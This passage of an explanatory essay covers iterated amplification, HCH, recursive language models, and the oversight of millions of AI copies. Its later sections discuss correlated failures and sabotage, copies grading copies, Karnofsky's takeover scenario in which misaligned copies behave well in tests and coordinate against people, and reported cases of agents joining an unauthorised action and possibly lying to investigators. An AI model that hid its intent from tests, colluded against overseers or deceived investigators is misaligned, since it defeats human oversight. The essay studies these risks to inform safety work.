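The equation can have many solutions unless some rule makes the splitting stop. If Hugh just repeats what the machine tells him, any answer satisfies the equation. Another reader worried about a "universal answer" that brainwashes the human who reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined when the splitting never ends, and said that someone would have to rule out bad solutions.

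A tree of limited depth avoids this problem. If every copy above the bottom level asks ten questions and there are six levels below the root, the number of nodes is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = (10⁷ − 1)/9 = 1,111,111.

Each round of iterated amplification adds one level to the tree. If the first model imitates a single human step and each round's learning is perfect, the model imitates a tree of 11 nodes after one round, 111 after two, and all 1,111,111 after six. H never consults more than ten copies about a question.

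### A million nodes without a million copies

The tree's size is the number of pieces of work in it, and a single copy could do them one after another. The copy at the root asks its first question and waits. The copy that receives the question does the same, and so on down to the bottom, where a copy answers and stops. With six levels below the root, at most seven copies exist at once, six of them waiting.

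Recent recursive language models, which call themselves on parts of a problem, work this way. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stack with one frame for each unfinished call. The model reads only the current frame, and when a call finishes, only its answer goes back to the frame that made the call. The system can move the waiting frames to external storage, as *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out, much as DeepSeek does with inactive sessions.

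The table shows how long the tree would take with different numbers of copies, if each node needs 15 minutes and asks its ten questions all at once. The total work is about 278,000 hours in every row.

| Copies running at once | Time to answer the root question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 450,000 | 2¼ hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1¾ hours |

Going from 450,000 copies to a million saves only half an hour, because no level can be finished until the levels below it are. If every question depends on the answer to the one before, the tree takes 32 years however many copies there are. Copies that think 100 times as fast as people would finish that tree in about four months.

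Distillation saves much more. If the model already imitates a tree with five levels below its root, one call replaces 111,111 nodes, and the whole question takes 11 calls. After another round it takes one. The developer pays for this saving in advance. Suppose each round needs a million training questions, each with ten calls to the model and one to the stand-in for H. Six rounds then take 66 million calls, about as many as running the full tree 60 times. Distillation would be wasteful for a single question, but worth the cost for a model that will answer thousands. (This leaves out the computation for the training itself.)

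Copies can also save work by reusing answers. A tree of copies working on a mathematical problem might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the non-profit research organisation Ought, describes a cache that stores each answer and returns it when the same question comes up again.

A shortage of chips would therefore hinder amplification less than it would hinder the research workforce in the three-step strategy. A developer with a thousand copies could still run the tree and choose between waiting and training. The total computation and the length of the longest chain of dependent questions matter more than the number of copies running at once.

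### Fresh copies and what they forget

The copies in a tree run only briefly, which keeps them from drifting but also stops them from learning anything that takes longer than one task. Ought describes the basic scheme using a human worker who has 15 minutes for each task. If a problem needs two hours of background reading, that worker runs out of time before starting on the problem itself. Someone has to divide the reading too, so that no copy needs to do all of it.

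Ought reviews several ways to relax this limit. The simplest is a relay, in which each worker leaves notes for the next. The relay can work on a problem for as long as the developer can afford, but each worker has only 15 minutes to read the notes and add to them. A worker who spends 12 minutes reading has three left to make progress.

A worker in a tree may have to wait for answers to its questions. If the clock keeps running during the wait, the root worker's 15 minutes limit the time available to the entire tree. If the clock stops, the worker may use the wait as extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock and, each time an answer arrives, give a new worker the workspace with the questions and answers so far. The new worker knows only what the old one wrote down.

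Pointers let copies work with data too large for one copy to read. A pointer is a label that stands for some text, and a copy can pass it on without reading the text. A copy asked to sort a list of a million items can't read the whole list, but it can hold a pointer to the list and ask other copies to sort parts of it. Pointers also make the cache more useful, because a copy that splits "multiply #1 by #2" into smaller tasks without looking at either number produces a plan that can be reused for every pair of numbers.

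In a stronger variant, which Christiano called strong HCH, copies can hold conversations. People now call the basic form "weak HCH". After answering a question, a copy remembers the exchange, and its parent can send a follow-up. The parent can also go back to the copy as it was before an earlier message and ask something else. Ought notes that nobody can do this with a human worker, because a person's state of mind can't be stored and resumed. An AI copy's context is text, so the developer can restore it exactly. Copies therefore have some memory, but it doesn't build up unnoticed, since the parent can always return to an earlier version.

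The variant closest to a workforce keeps every workspace open after its first answer. Copies keep returning to the workspaces, each making a small improvement or passing if it sees none. When an answer changes, the system flags every workspace that used the old answer, and copies revise them. A mistake near the root no longer has to ruin the result. But the project now has a long shared history, and a misleading note in it can influence later copies, as in any shared memory. The project also needs a way to decide which workspace to work on next, because no copy can see more than one.

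*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives a compact way to describe such choices. If x is the full record of everything written so far, Π(x) is the part that the model sees at the next step. The only requirement is

Π(Π(x)) = Π(x),

which means that applying the rule again reveals nothing more. The basic tree shows only the current question and its answers. Other rules show the last few thousand tokens, or passages found by a search, or a summary. Each of them is a decision about what a copy remembers, and none requires any change to the weights.

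### What the variants could compute in principle

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compares these variants using complexity classes, which group problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. His *Weak HCH accesses EXP* strengthens the result for weak HCH. The analysis assumes that training finds a perfect model and that the human can solve any problem in the class P, which contains the problems solvable in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A proposal reaches a class if, for every problem in that class, the human has some strategy that makes the perfect model answer correctly.

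The table includes two versions of debate, a related proposal in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

| Class | Problems in the class | What Hubinger lists as reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | A model that imitates the human alone |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory, in any amount of time | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Weak HCH |
| NEXP | "Yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
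| R | Solvable by some program that always finishes | Strong HCH |

These are lower limits, so a proposal might turn out to reach further than its row in the table.

The proofs have the human simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. In Hubinger's earlier proof, each question contains the entire tape, and each copy carries out one step and passes the new tape to the next copy. The tape must therefore be short enough for a human to read, which limits this proof to PSPACE.

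In the improved proof, copies answer questions about single steps and cells instead of writing out the tape. One copy answers "What state is the machine in after step i, and what symbol is it reading?" Another answers "What symbol is j cells away?" Each can work out its answer from the answers to a few similar questions about step i − 1. Even enormous values of i and j take few digits to write, so short questions can cover an exponentially long calculation.

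Strong HCH can solve more problems because pointers remove the limit on the tape's length. A copy holds pointers to the text on either side of the Turing machine's current position, changes one symbol and passes the pointers on. The tree can therefore solve any problem in R, the class of problems that a computer can solve at all. Letting the copies hold conversations or keep long-term memories could make this quicker, but couldn't let the tree solve problems outside R.

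These results are far from a practical method because they require so many questions. In the improved proof, the number of questions at least doubles with each step of the calculation, so 100 steps need more than 10³⁰ questions if every copy starts from nothing. Most of these are repeats, so with a cache, about 10,000 different questions would be enough.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves a similar result for language models. If a model's context can hold S(n) tokens for a problem of size n, recursive calls let it solve any problem that takes up to exp(O(S(n))) steps, so adding a fixed amount of context multiplies the possible number of steps. A model that works in one continuous context would need a context that grows as fast as the number of steps. With a context of polynomial size, the recursive model can solve the problems in EXP, as weak HCH can.

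A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that such results are bad news for safety. He reasoned that no physical machine can solve large problems outside P in a reasonable time, so safety arguments that assume the perfect model in the proofs won't apply to any real model. Another reader took the proofs as analogies that show how each scheme could outperform a person. He pointed out that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, while people have limits. For example, he can solve a small logic puzzle from a class that probably lies outside P, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P.

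The table seems to show that short-lived copies with small contexts face no absolute barrier, and that pointers add more than any other change to the basic tree. It doesn't show that a person could find the right way to split a real problem, because every strategy in the proofs follows a program that someone already has.

### Early experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on five small computing tasks. One involved a rule σ that sends each of 64 items to another item. The model had to say where an item x ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. A short program took the human's place and split the question with

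σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

To find where x goes after 32 applications, the program queries the model for where x goes after 16, then for where that item goes after another 16. It can compute the answer for two or three applications without the model. The model learned those cases first, which let the program compute answers for four to seven applications, and so on up to 63.

The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the true answers. It used about twice as much computation per question. The program that replaced the human had to split only 6,000 to 24,000 questions per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers. If people had done the splitting, this difference would have determined whether the method was affordable.

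The experiment shows that the loop can be stable even though the model learns from answers it helped produce. It provides no evidence about whether people can split interesting questions, as the paper acknowledges, because each task came with a known way to split it. The model was also always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating.

Ought studied "factored cognition", in which many people solve a complex problem together while each sees only a small part of it. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), its researchers wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was plausible. Participants were no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when they judged only the main claim, but they did better than chance with one or two levels of supporting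 argument.

These results modestly support amplification. Ought called the analysis exploratory and discussed the limitations of its methods. The participants judged arguments that the researchers had already divided into steps, so they never had to split a problem themselves. As Owain Evans noted when he shared the results, the experiment used people and no machine learning, so it did not test distillation.

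### Recursive models in 2025 and 2026

Language models can now do much of the splitting that the early experiments left to a program or a person. In a recursive language model, the top-level call divides a long text into chunks, writes a question about each, sends the questions to further calls and combines the replies. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) presents this as a way to handle text that is too long for the model's context. Some other systems summarise the text as they go, which may lose details. Others let the model divide up a task but can't accept an input longer than its context.

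*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a recursive GPT-5-mini did better than an ordinary GPT-5 on difficult tests with long texts, at a lower cost per question. GPT-5-mini is the smaller and cheaper of the two models. According to the survey, recursion helps because it keeps each context short, and models become less accurate as their contexts grow.

The main assumption behind amplification is that several copies working together can do better than one. Here a group of weaker copies did better than one stronger model, without a human to coordinate them. But long texts are an unusually favourable case, because a book or a large body of code already comes in parts, and many questions about it concern only one part. The survey's claim that recursion avoids the loss of accuracy "entirely" is too strong. If a remark in chapter 2 contradicts one in chapter 30, a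 copy that reads only one of those chapters has no reason to report either remark.

Other recent work tests the distillation half of the loop. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a language model for reasoning and coding, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as software problems with tests that a program could run. When progress levelled off, they replaced the examples from which training had started with the improved model's answers. This gave them a better starting model, which they trained again on harder tasks. They report that this was an efficient way to improve the model further.

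*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to train models without explicit rewards. Each generation of a model tries to solve planning problems. The researchers discard the failed attempts, add the rest to the earlier data and train the next generation on all of it. The models became significantly better at planning without instructions from people or help from a separate planning program.

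In both cases something other than the model can check the answers. Christiano designed iterated amplification for questions that have no such check, so it has to rely on how H combines answers instead. These results make it more plausible that a model can keep improving by training on its own best work, but they don't involve the human judgement that is supposed to keep iterated amplification safe. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* warns that choosing which outputs to keep acts as a hidden reward, which could conflict with the model's safety training. A developer who trained on an amplified system's outputs would face the same danger if the selection favoured persuasive answers over correct ones.

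### Problems that resist division

The strongest doubts about amplification concern problems that people solve by slowly coming to understand them. A reader asked Christiano what the hardest problem was that a tree with ten levels could solve, if each person in it thought for one day and asked ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, which amounts to three million years of human work. Christiano guessed that the tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the copies could use pointers, though he said it was hard to know and most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what a typical person in the tree would spend the day doing.

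Someone who spends a year learning calculus also takes one small step at a time, and in principle a different person could take each step. The result depends on how much passes from one step to the next. A student keeps habits and intuitions from earlier steps, including a sense of which methods are likely to work, while the copies in a tree can pass on only what they write down. The tree could work if most of what makes a mathematician good can be put into notes and short questions. Otherwise, adding more copies will not make up for what the notes leave out.

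Iterated amplification has an answer that HCH lacks, because its model also learns between rounds. Copies of the first model might work through a calculus problem slowly and clumsily, consulting definitions at every step. Once the developer has trained a new model on thousands of such solutions, its copies are fluent from the start. Christiano and colleagues stress that the trained model doesn't have to follow the steps that produced its training data, and may learn to treat a problem as a whole. This is a good reply for subjects where the slow method works, but not for problems on which the copies and the human make no progress, since there would be no solutions to learn from.

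They also argue that the division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy, the developer can still train on their answers. Copies can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel. Human organisations often achieve more than individuals despite office politics and competing careers, which a developer doesn't have to manage among copies.

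Small gains are useful only if distillation preserves them. Suppose each round of amplification makes answers 10% better by some measure. After 25 rounds with perfect distillation, the model would be about 11 times as good as at the start. If each distillation lost 5% of the quality, the model would be only about three times as good, and if each lost 10%, it would get slightly worse every round. Even in 2018 experiments on toy tasks, where the correct way to split each question was known in advance, the imitating model fell a little short of its target.

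H's caution also limits the gains. A cautious H might refuse to rely on an argument that no single copy could follow from start to finish, or on a copy's hunch that an approach will work. Christiano expected such caution to make the system less capable but more likely to reflect the human's interests, and did not know whether a prudent human could achieve both capability and alignment.

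## Failures and oversight in a very large population

The person at the top of a tree of assistants reads a few answers and never sees most of the work behind them. With a million copies, the people in charge see an even smaller share. A developer may have good reason to trust one copy and still worry about a million, because failures that are rare in one copy happen often across so many, and nobody has time to check all their work.

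### A failure on most days

Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of doing something seriously harmful. A developer running a single copy would wait about 2,700 years, on average, for the first failure. If copies fail independently, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula used earlier for at least one success in N attempts. That chance is 36% for 450,000 copies. For a million copies, it is 63%, with an average of one failure per day.

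Whether failures are tolerable in a large population of copies depends on how much harm one failing copy can do. A city of a million people also has residents who do serious harm, and it survives because the harm each can do is limited. A copy that answers customers' emails is similarly limited, but one that prepares training data for the next model could do far more damage, since its sabotage might affect every copy of that model.

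The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that copies fail independently, because they all share the same weights. A fault in the weights can affect every copy that encounters the same trigger, such as a software update or a document that many copies read. If each copy's risk stays the same, the average number of failures doesn't change, but the failures cluster. If copies fail in groups of a thousand, a group fails on about one day in a thousand, or once every 2.7 years. In the extreme case, all million copies fail together on one day in a million.

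Having failures bunched together helps if any single failure would be a catastrophe, because catastrophes become much rarer. It hurts if people can deal with one bad copy but not with a thousand at once. It also deprives the developer of the small accidents that would otherwise happen most days and whose causes could be studied, so the developer might see nothing wrong for years.

### Three copies instead of one

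Failures matter more in a tree, where one bad answer can spoil every answer above it. If ten copies contribute to an answer and each has a 1% chance of ruining it, the answer is ruined almost 10% of the time. In the earlier tree of 1,111,111 nodes, a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each node gives a 67% chance that at least one node fails. A model that learns to imitate the tree may learn its failures too, so the next round of amplification would start from a less reliable model.

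Christiano's answer is reliability amplification, which combines several copies that usually behave well into a group that fails less often than any of them. In his version:

1. Three copies discuss the same question, and each proposes an answer.
2. Each copy approves every proposal it finds acceptable.
3. The system picks at random from the proposals with the most approvals.

If three copies vote at each node, two can outvote one that has failed, provided they recognise good proposals. A bad answer then wins only if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of about 3ε² if each fails independently with probability ε. If ε is one in a million, voting lowers the risk at each node to about three in a trillion, and the risk for the whole tree falls from 67% to about 0.0003%. Voting requires at least three times as much computation.

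Voting could also stop failures from building up over repeated rounds. Suppose each round of amplification multiplies the failure rate, ε, by ten. Voting then turns 10ε into 3(10ε)², or 300ε², which is smaller than ε whenever ε is below one in 300. A developer who starts below that level could finish each round with a more reliable model. The copies would spend some of their time arguing, which would leave less for the question itself. Christiano hoped that further rounds of amplification would more than make up for this loss, but he wasn't certain they would.

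The procedure works only if the copies can agree on what a good answer looks like. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If the copies can't tell which answers are good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. On long projects, each copy may also have its own plan, and choosing one copy's next step commits the group to a plan that the others may not understand. The copies therefore have to write down a common plan that any of them could continue.

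He also assumes that the copies are about equally able, since a failing member much cleverer than the others could talk them into a bad choice. Copies of one model easily meet this condition because they share the same weights, but for the same reason they also make the same mistakes.

Suppose a share s of each copy's failures comes from the common weights, so that all three copies fail together on the same question. The chance of a bad answer after voting is then roughly

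sε + 3ε².

The table applies this to the tree, assuming that failures on different questions remain independent.

| Share of failures that all three copies have in common | Chance of failure at one node after voting | Chance of at least one failure in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 in a trillion | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1.1% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 11% |
| 50% | 1 in 2 million | 43% |
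| All | 1 in a million | 67% |

When failures are this rare, s is almost equal to the correlation r in the formula for the effective number of copies. In the experiments described earlier, copies of one model had correlations between about 0.45 and 0.9. If harmful acts were equally correlated, voting would leave the tree with a risk between 39% and 63%. Rare harmful acts may have different causes from the ordinary mistakes those experiments measured, such as wrong answers to maths problems, but even a small shared component is enough to undo most of the benefit of voting.

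Christiano recognised this limit. He imagined an argument clever enough to convince a copy of himself to sabotage the group's work. Showing the argument to ten copies wouldn't help, because it would convince all ten.

### Tested but alike, or different but untested

Keeping copies identical has an important advantage because one set of tests covers them all. If a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in 10,000 tasks of the same kind. The result applies to a million identical copies as well as to one. Testing each of a million diverged copies as thoroughly would take ten billion tests, and the copies would keep changing in the meantime. A developer might still want copies to diverge, since voting needs copies that fail differently.

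If the tests miss a flaw, though, all the identical copies have it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, described an extreme case in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest models, about ten minds will decide almost everything. He was talking about whose values those AIs would have, but copies of a model would also share its blind spots, so a population of ten million might have only ten different sets of them.

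Developers therefore seem to face a choice between copies that all have the same flaws and copies that no longer match the system they tested. Letting copies diverge may do more harm than good, because copies with different notes still have the same weights and can acquire new faults while keeping the old ones. The original tests would still be partly valid for them, though. The net effect depends on how quickly separate experience reduces shared errors compared with how quickly it creates untested behaviour, which the experiments on correlated errors didn't measure.

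### Restarts, short episodes and sampling

Restarts solve only half of the problem. They limit divergence, at the price of lost experience, but leave the shared flaws in place.

Short episodes also limit what each copy sees. Christiano suggested that a tree could divide a complicated question into pieces so simple that none could contain an argument capable of corrupting a copy. He called this security amplification. A flaw shared by every copy would then do no harm as long as no piece was complex enough to trigger it. Simple questions would also be easier to test thoroughly. He estimated that ten people could write two million test questions a year, and that deliberately looking for dangerous ones would make the search 10 to 1,000 times as effective. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions would contain no trigger, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

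A very large population would use up that margin quickly. If a million copies each answer a new question every 15 minutes, they answer 96 million questions a day. Even if a system passes 100 million random tests without a failure, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to three in 100 million, which would mean about three failures a day across the million copies.

But if 100,000 of the copies spent a year running tests, they could complete about 3.5 billion. If no test found a failure, the other 900,000 copies together could be expected to fail at most about once every two weeks. This assumes that the tests resemble the real work and that whatever checks the results can reliably recognise a failure, which a copy with the same flaw may not be able to do.

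Security amplification also loses abilities that nobody can break into smaller steps. Someone who learned French from thousands of examples may be able to translate a sentence but not explain how. If no copy is allowed to see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough division the tree's best output might be advice to consult a dictionary. Christiano proposed accepting such losses, hoping that the remaining simple steps would still be enough to build up any kind of reasoning.

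The developer could instead let copies diverge and regularly examine a random sample. If a share f of the copies has acquired a fault, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses this calculation for a proposed audit in which independent auditors pick pieces of AI-assisted research and ask the responsible staff to explain them without help from AI. The first two rows of the table come from that paper, and the last applies the formula to a rarer fault.

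| Share with the fault | Sample for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The sample doesn't have to grow with the population, so checking it takes little of a large workforce's time. If examining a copy takes a full day of its time, checking 4,603 copies uses less than half a percent of a million-copy workforce's day. The copies also keep their experience. But sampling is useful only for faults that have spread. To have a 90% chance of finding a single bad copy among a million, the developer would have to examine 900,000. An examination that doesn't trigger the fault will miss it in every copy.

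Short episodes are probably the best solution for work that people know how to divide. For long research projects, sampling can reveal that much of the workforce has drifted, which gives the developer a reason to restart it. Neither method reliably catches a flaw that all the copies have had since training and that appears only in unusual circumstances.

### Five million readers

A million copies that each produce ten tokens per second write about 860 billion tokens a day, or roughly 650 billion words. At 250 words per minute, a person can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour day. Reading all the output would take 5.4 million people working full time, and they would have no time to check a calculation or run a program.

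This figure overstates the problem in one respect, because most of the text is intermediate reasoning, and managers oversee employees without reading their thoughts. If finished work makes up 1% of the text, 54,000 people could read all of it. That may still be too many, since few people could judge advanced research. Reading only the finished work would also miss reasoning that revealed a bad intention behind acceptable work.

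Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. They cite a post by an OpenAI researcher who said that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read what another had written. The researcher thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

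Investigators have had the same difficulty with far fewer than a million copies. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes a three-person team that examined misconduct by a large group of OpenAI agents. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because reading the records by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The investigators didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have.

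### Copies that check copies

A population able to write 860 billion tokens a day could also read them. If checking takes as long as doing, half the copies could check the other half's work, and people would need to look only at the disputed cases.

Theory gives a surprisingly strong version of this reply. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study how much of a debate between two AI systems the judge must read. Suppose that one debater writes out every step of a long calculation. The other either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation is a circuit with m simple operations, the judge needs to read at most

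log₂(m) + 3 bits.

When the debate is about a computation of a trillion operations, about as many as the population's tokens in a day, the judge reads 43 bits, most of which give the location of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

The result depends on the idealised assumptions that the debaters have unlimited ability, the question has an exact answer, and the judge can check any single step. But a research report includes steps such as "this experiment is representative", which nobody can verify by reading three bits. The proof also assumes that the opponent will find any error. If the opponent is a copy with the same blind spot as the copy that wrote the calculation, it would accept the calculation, and the judge would never look at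 the faulty step.

Experiments can test how much of this holds in practice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to propose solutions to maths problems and to criticise them. A smaller model with fixed weights decided whether to accept each solution, and its verdict served as the reward for both roles.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge kept roughly its earlier accuracy for much longer. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. This is the best evidence here for letting copies check copies, because the critic was useful in exposing errors even though it had the same weights as the proposer.

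In early trials without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but prevented the critic from explaining complicated points. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model proposed and criticised answers to programming and logic problems, and the weaker one judged them. Adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge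 checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

These conditions are hard to meet in a population of equals. If the critic and the judge are copies of the same model with the same time and tools, the critic has no advantage. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, critic and judge were about equally good at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked much less for itself once a critic had spoken. A developer might restore the advantage by giving the critic more time or letting it run tests. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

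Human judges may gain more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about unfamiliar technologies. The researchers chose topics and judges so that about half of the people began with a mistaken general belief. The share of people who picked the correct claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Hearing a single expert argue for one side didn't help. An accuracy of 57.6% is only modestly better than guessing between two claims, but a weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%.

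Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% when the researchers didn't prompt it with a belief, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both had much less room to improve than the people did. Adding more AI judges never significantly improved a group's accuracy. When copies of the same model discussed a case, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In groups of different models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often, which is some reason to use different models as judges even when their errors partly overlap.

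Judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which nine models marked other models' exam answers without seeing the correct answers. A 72-billion-weight Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version with known answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A copy of the judge would resemble it more than any other system could.

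Goel and colleagues found, as Kim, Garg and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also found that when a stronger model was trained on a weaker model's labels, it improved more if the two were less alike. Differences between models therefore seem useful for training as well as for grading.

The task gets harder if the copies must supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The gap in ability is 400 Elo points, which in chess means the weaker player scores about one point in eleven on average. Oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, but only 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in three other games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. The rates fall further as the overseen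 systems get stronger. They come from a fitted model of simple games, so they are only a rough guide.

Even a good checker leaves people with a lot to read. Suppose the million copies divide their daily output into 86 million tasks of 10,000 tokens, and the checker wrongly flags one task in a thousand. That would produce about 86,000 false alarms a day, and it would take 5,400 full-time readers to go through them and find perhaps one real failure. A second check could remove most of the false alarms, but only if it didn't make the same mistakes as the first.

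According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading AI developer has been documented using scalable-oversight protocols such as debate in production. Copies can catch many of each other's mistakes on problems with clear answers, so the volume of text alone does not defeat amplification. The evidence that they can catch faults shared by the author, critic and judge is much weaker.

### If the copies acted together

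Karnofsky considers a different danger, that the copies might act together against people. On Cold Takes, he argues that AIs with ordinary human abilities could overthrow humanity through numbers alone if they somehow came to want to and were willing to coordinate. He estimates that there could be several hundred million copies, more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. With rented hardware and more efficient ways of using it, their number might reach the billions.

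In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky argues that a very large number of AIs as capable as the most capable humans, with values different from ours, would be enough to justify serious concern. He frames the argument this way because people disagree about what an AI much cleverer than any human could do.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but expects that a large population would find some hardware that people couldn't shut down, perhaps with the help of human allies. He argues that AIs belonging to rival companies wouldn't keep one another in check if they were willing to cooperate against people. He does expect warning signs, but compares the AIs to rebels in a revolution, most of whom avoid hopeless attacks and wait for a real chance of winning. If he is right, copies with bad goals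 could behave well in every test.

The argument shows what would follow if the copies were misaligned and coordinated, but not how likely either is. It also depends on there being a very large number of copies. A million would be one for every 8,000 people on Earth, so a developer with that many would have something closer to a very large company than a rival civilisation, at least until the copies obtained more hardware.

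How easily the copies could coordinate depends on how alike they are. Identical copies would have the same goals and could predict one another's choices, so they might act together with little communication. Copies that had developed different goals might compete or report each other to people, which would give some protection. Short-lived copies in a tree would have little chance to plan together, though they could still all respond to the same situation in the same harmful way.

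METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised action (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). If agents failed rarely and independently, a majority would practically never take part in the same failure.

Karnofsky also told Wiblin that a large population of safe AIs might protect people by keeping dangerous AIs in check, much as law-abiding people outnumber the world's many ill-intentioned people and mostly keep them in check. This would work if the dangerous AIs came from a careless competitor or from a few copies that had gone wrong. It would not help against a flaw in the safe population's own weights, because every additional copy would have the flaw too.

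## Whether the copies could do the alignment research

Even if a developer could safely run many copies, the three-step strategy would still depend on the copies solving problems that people have not solved. Having many copies helps much more with some of that work than with the rest.

### The case from headcount

*How large of an army could you make* estimates that in 2022 people did about 547 years of work per day on making AI more capable and 0.2 years on safety, though its count of 100 safety researchers gives 0.27. Its central forecast for 2050 is that the copies would do about 270,000 years of work per day, roughly 500 times the 2022 effort on capabilities and a million times the effort on safety.

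The copies could do far more work than human safety researchers even if the forecast is much too high. At the bottom of the post's 80% interval for 2050, the copies do the work of only 100,000 people, which is half the number who worked on AI in 2022 but a thousand times the number who worked on safety. The post also predicted that the copies would be cheap to run, estimating that the energy for an hour of human-level thought would cost about $3.13 even with 2022 hardware.

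But the baseline measures how much safety research people were doing, and nobody knows how much research alignment requires. If the field as it was in 2022 would have needed a thousand years to solve alignment, the copies in the central forecast could do that much work in less than half a day, provided they could divide it among themselves.

The comparison also treats each human-equivalent as a competent safety researcher. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers running on GPT-5 is 70,000 times the post's count of safety researchers. Those workers did not solve alignment, because they matched people only on tasks GPT-5 could already do.

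How the developer divides the copies matters too. In the post's figures, about one AI researcher in 2,000 worked on safety. Assigning a tenth of the copies to alignment would make that share 200 times larger, but the other nine tenths could be building the more capable systems that the safety work has to keep up with.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI adopted a plan much like the three-step strategy when it created a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then run it with a large amount of computing power to align systems more capable than people. It planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its tools could detect them. OpenAI set a goal of four years and promised the team a fifth of the computing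 power it had secured at the time.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. That is a reason to be wary of any strategy that relies on a developer's promise to reserve chips for safety, since a large workforce of copies would need far more chips than a team of people did. The team's end is not evidence that an automated researcher would fail, because the team never got as far as running one at scale.

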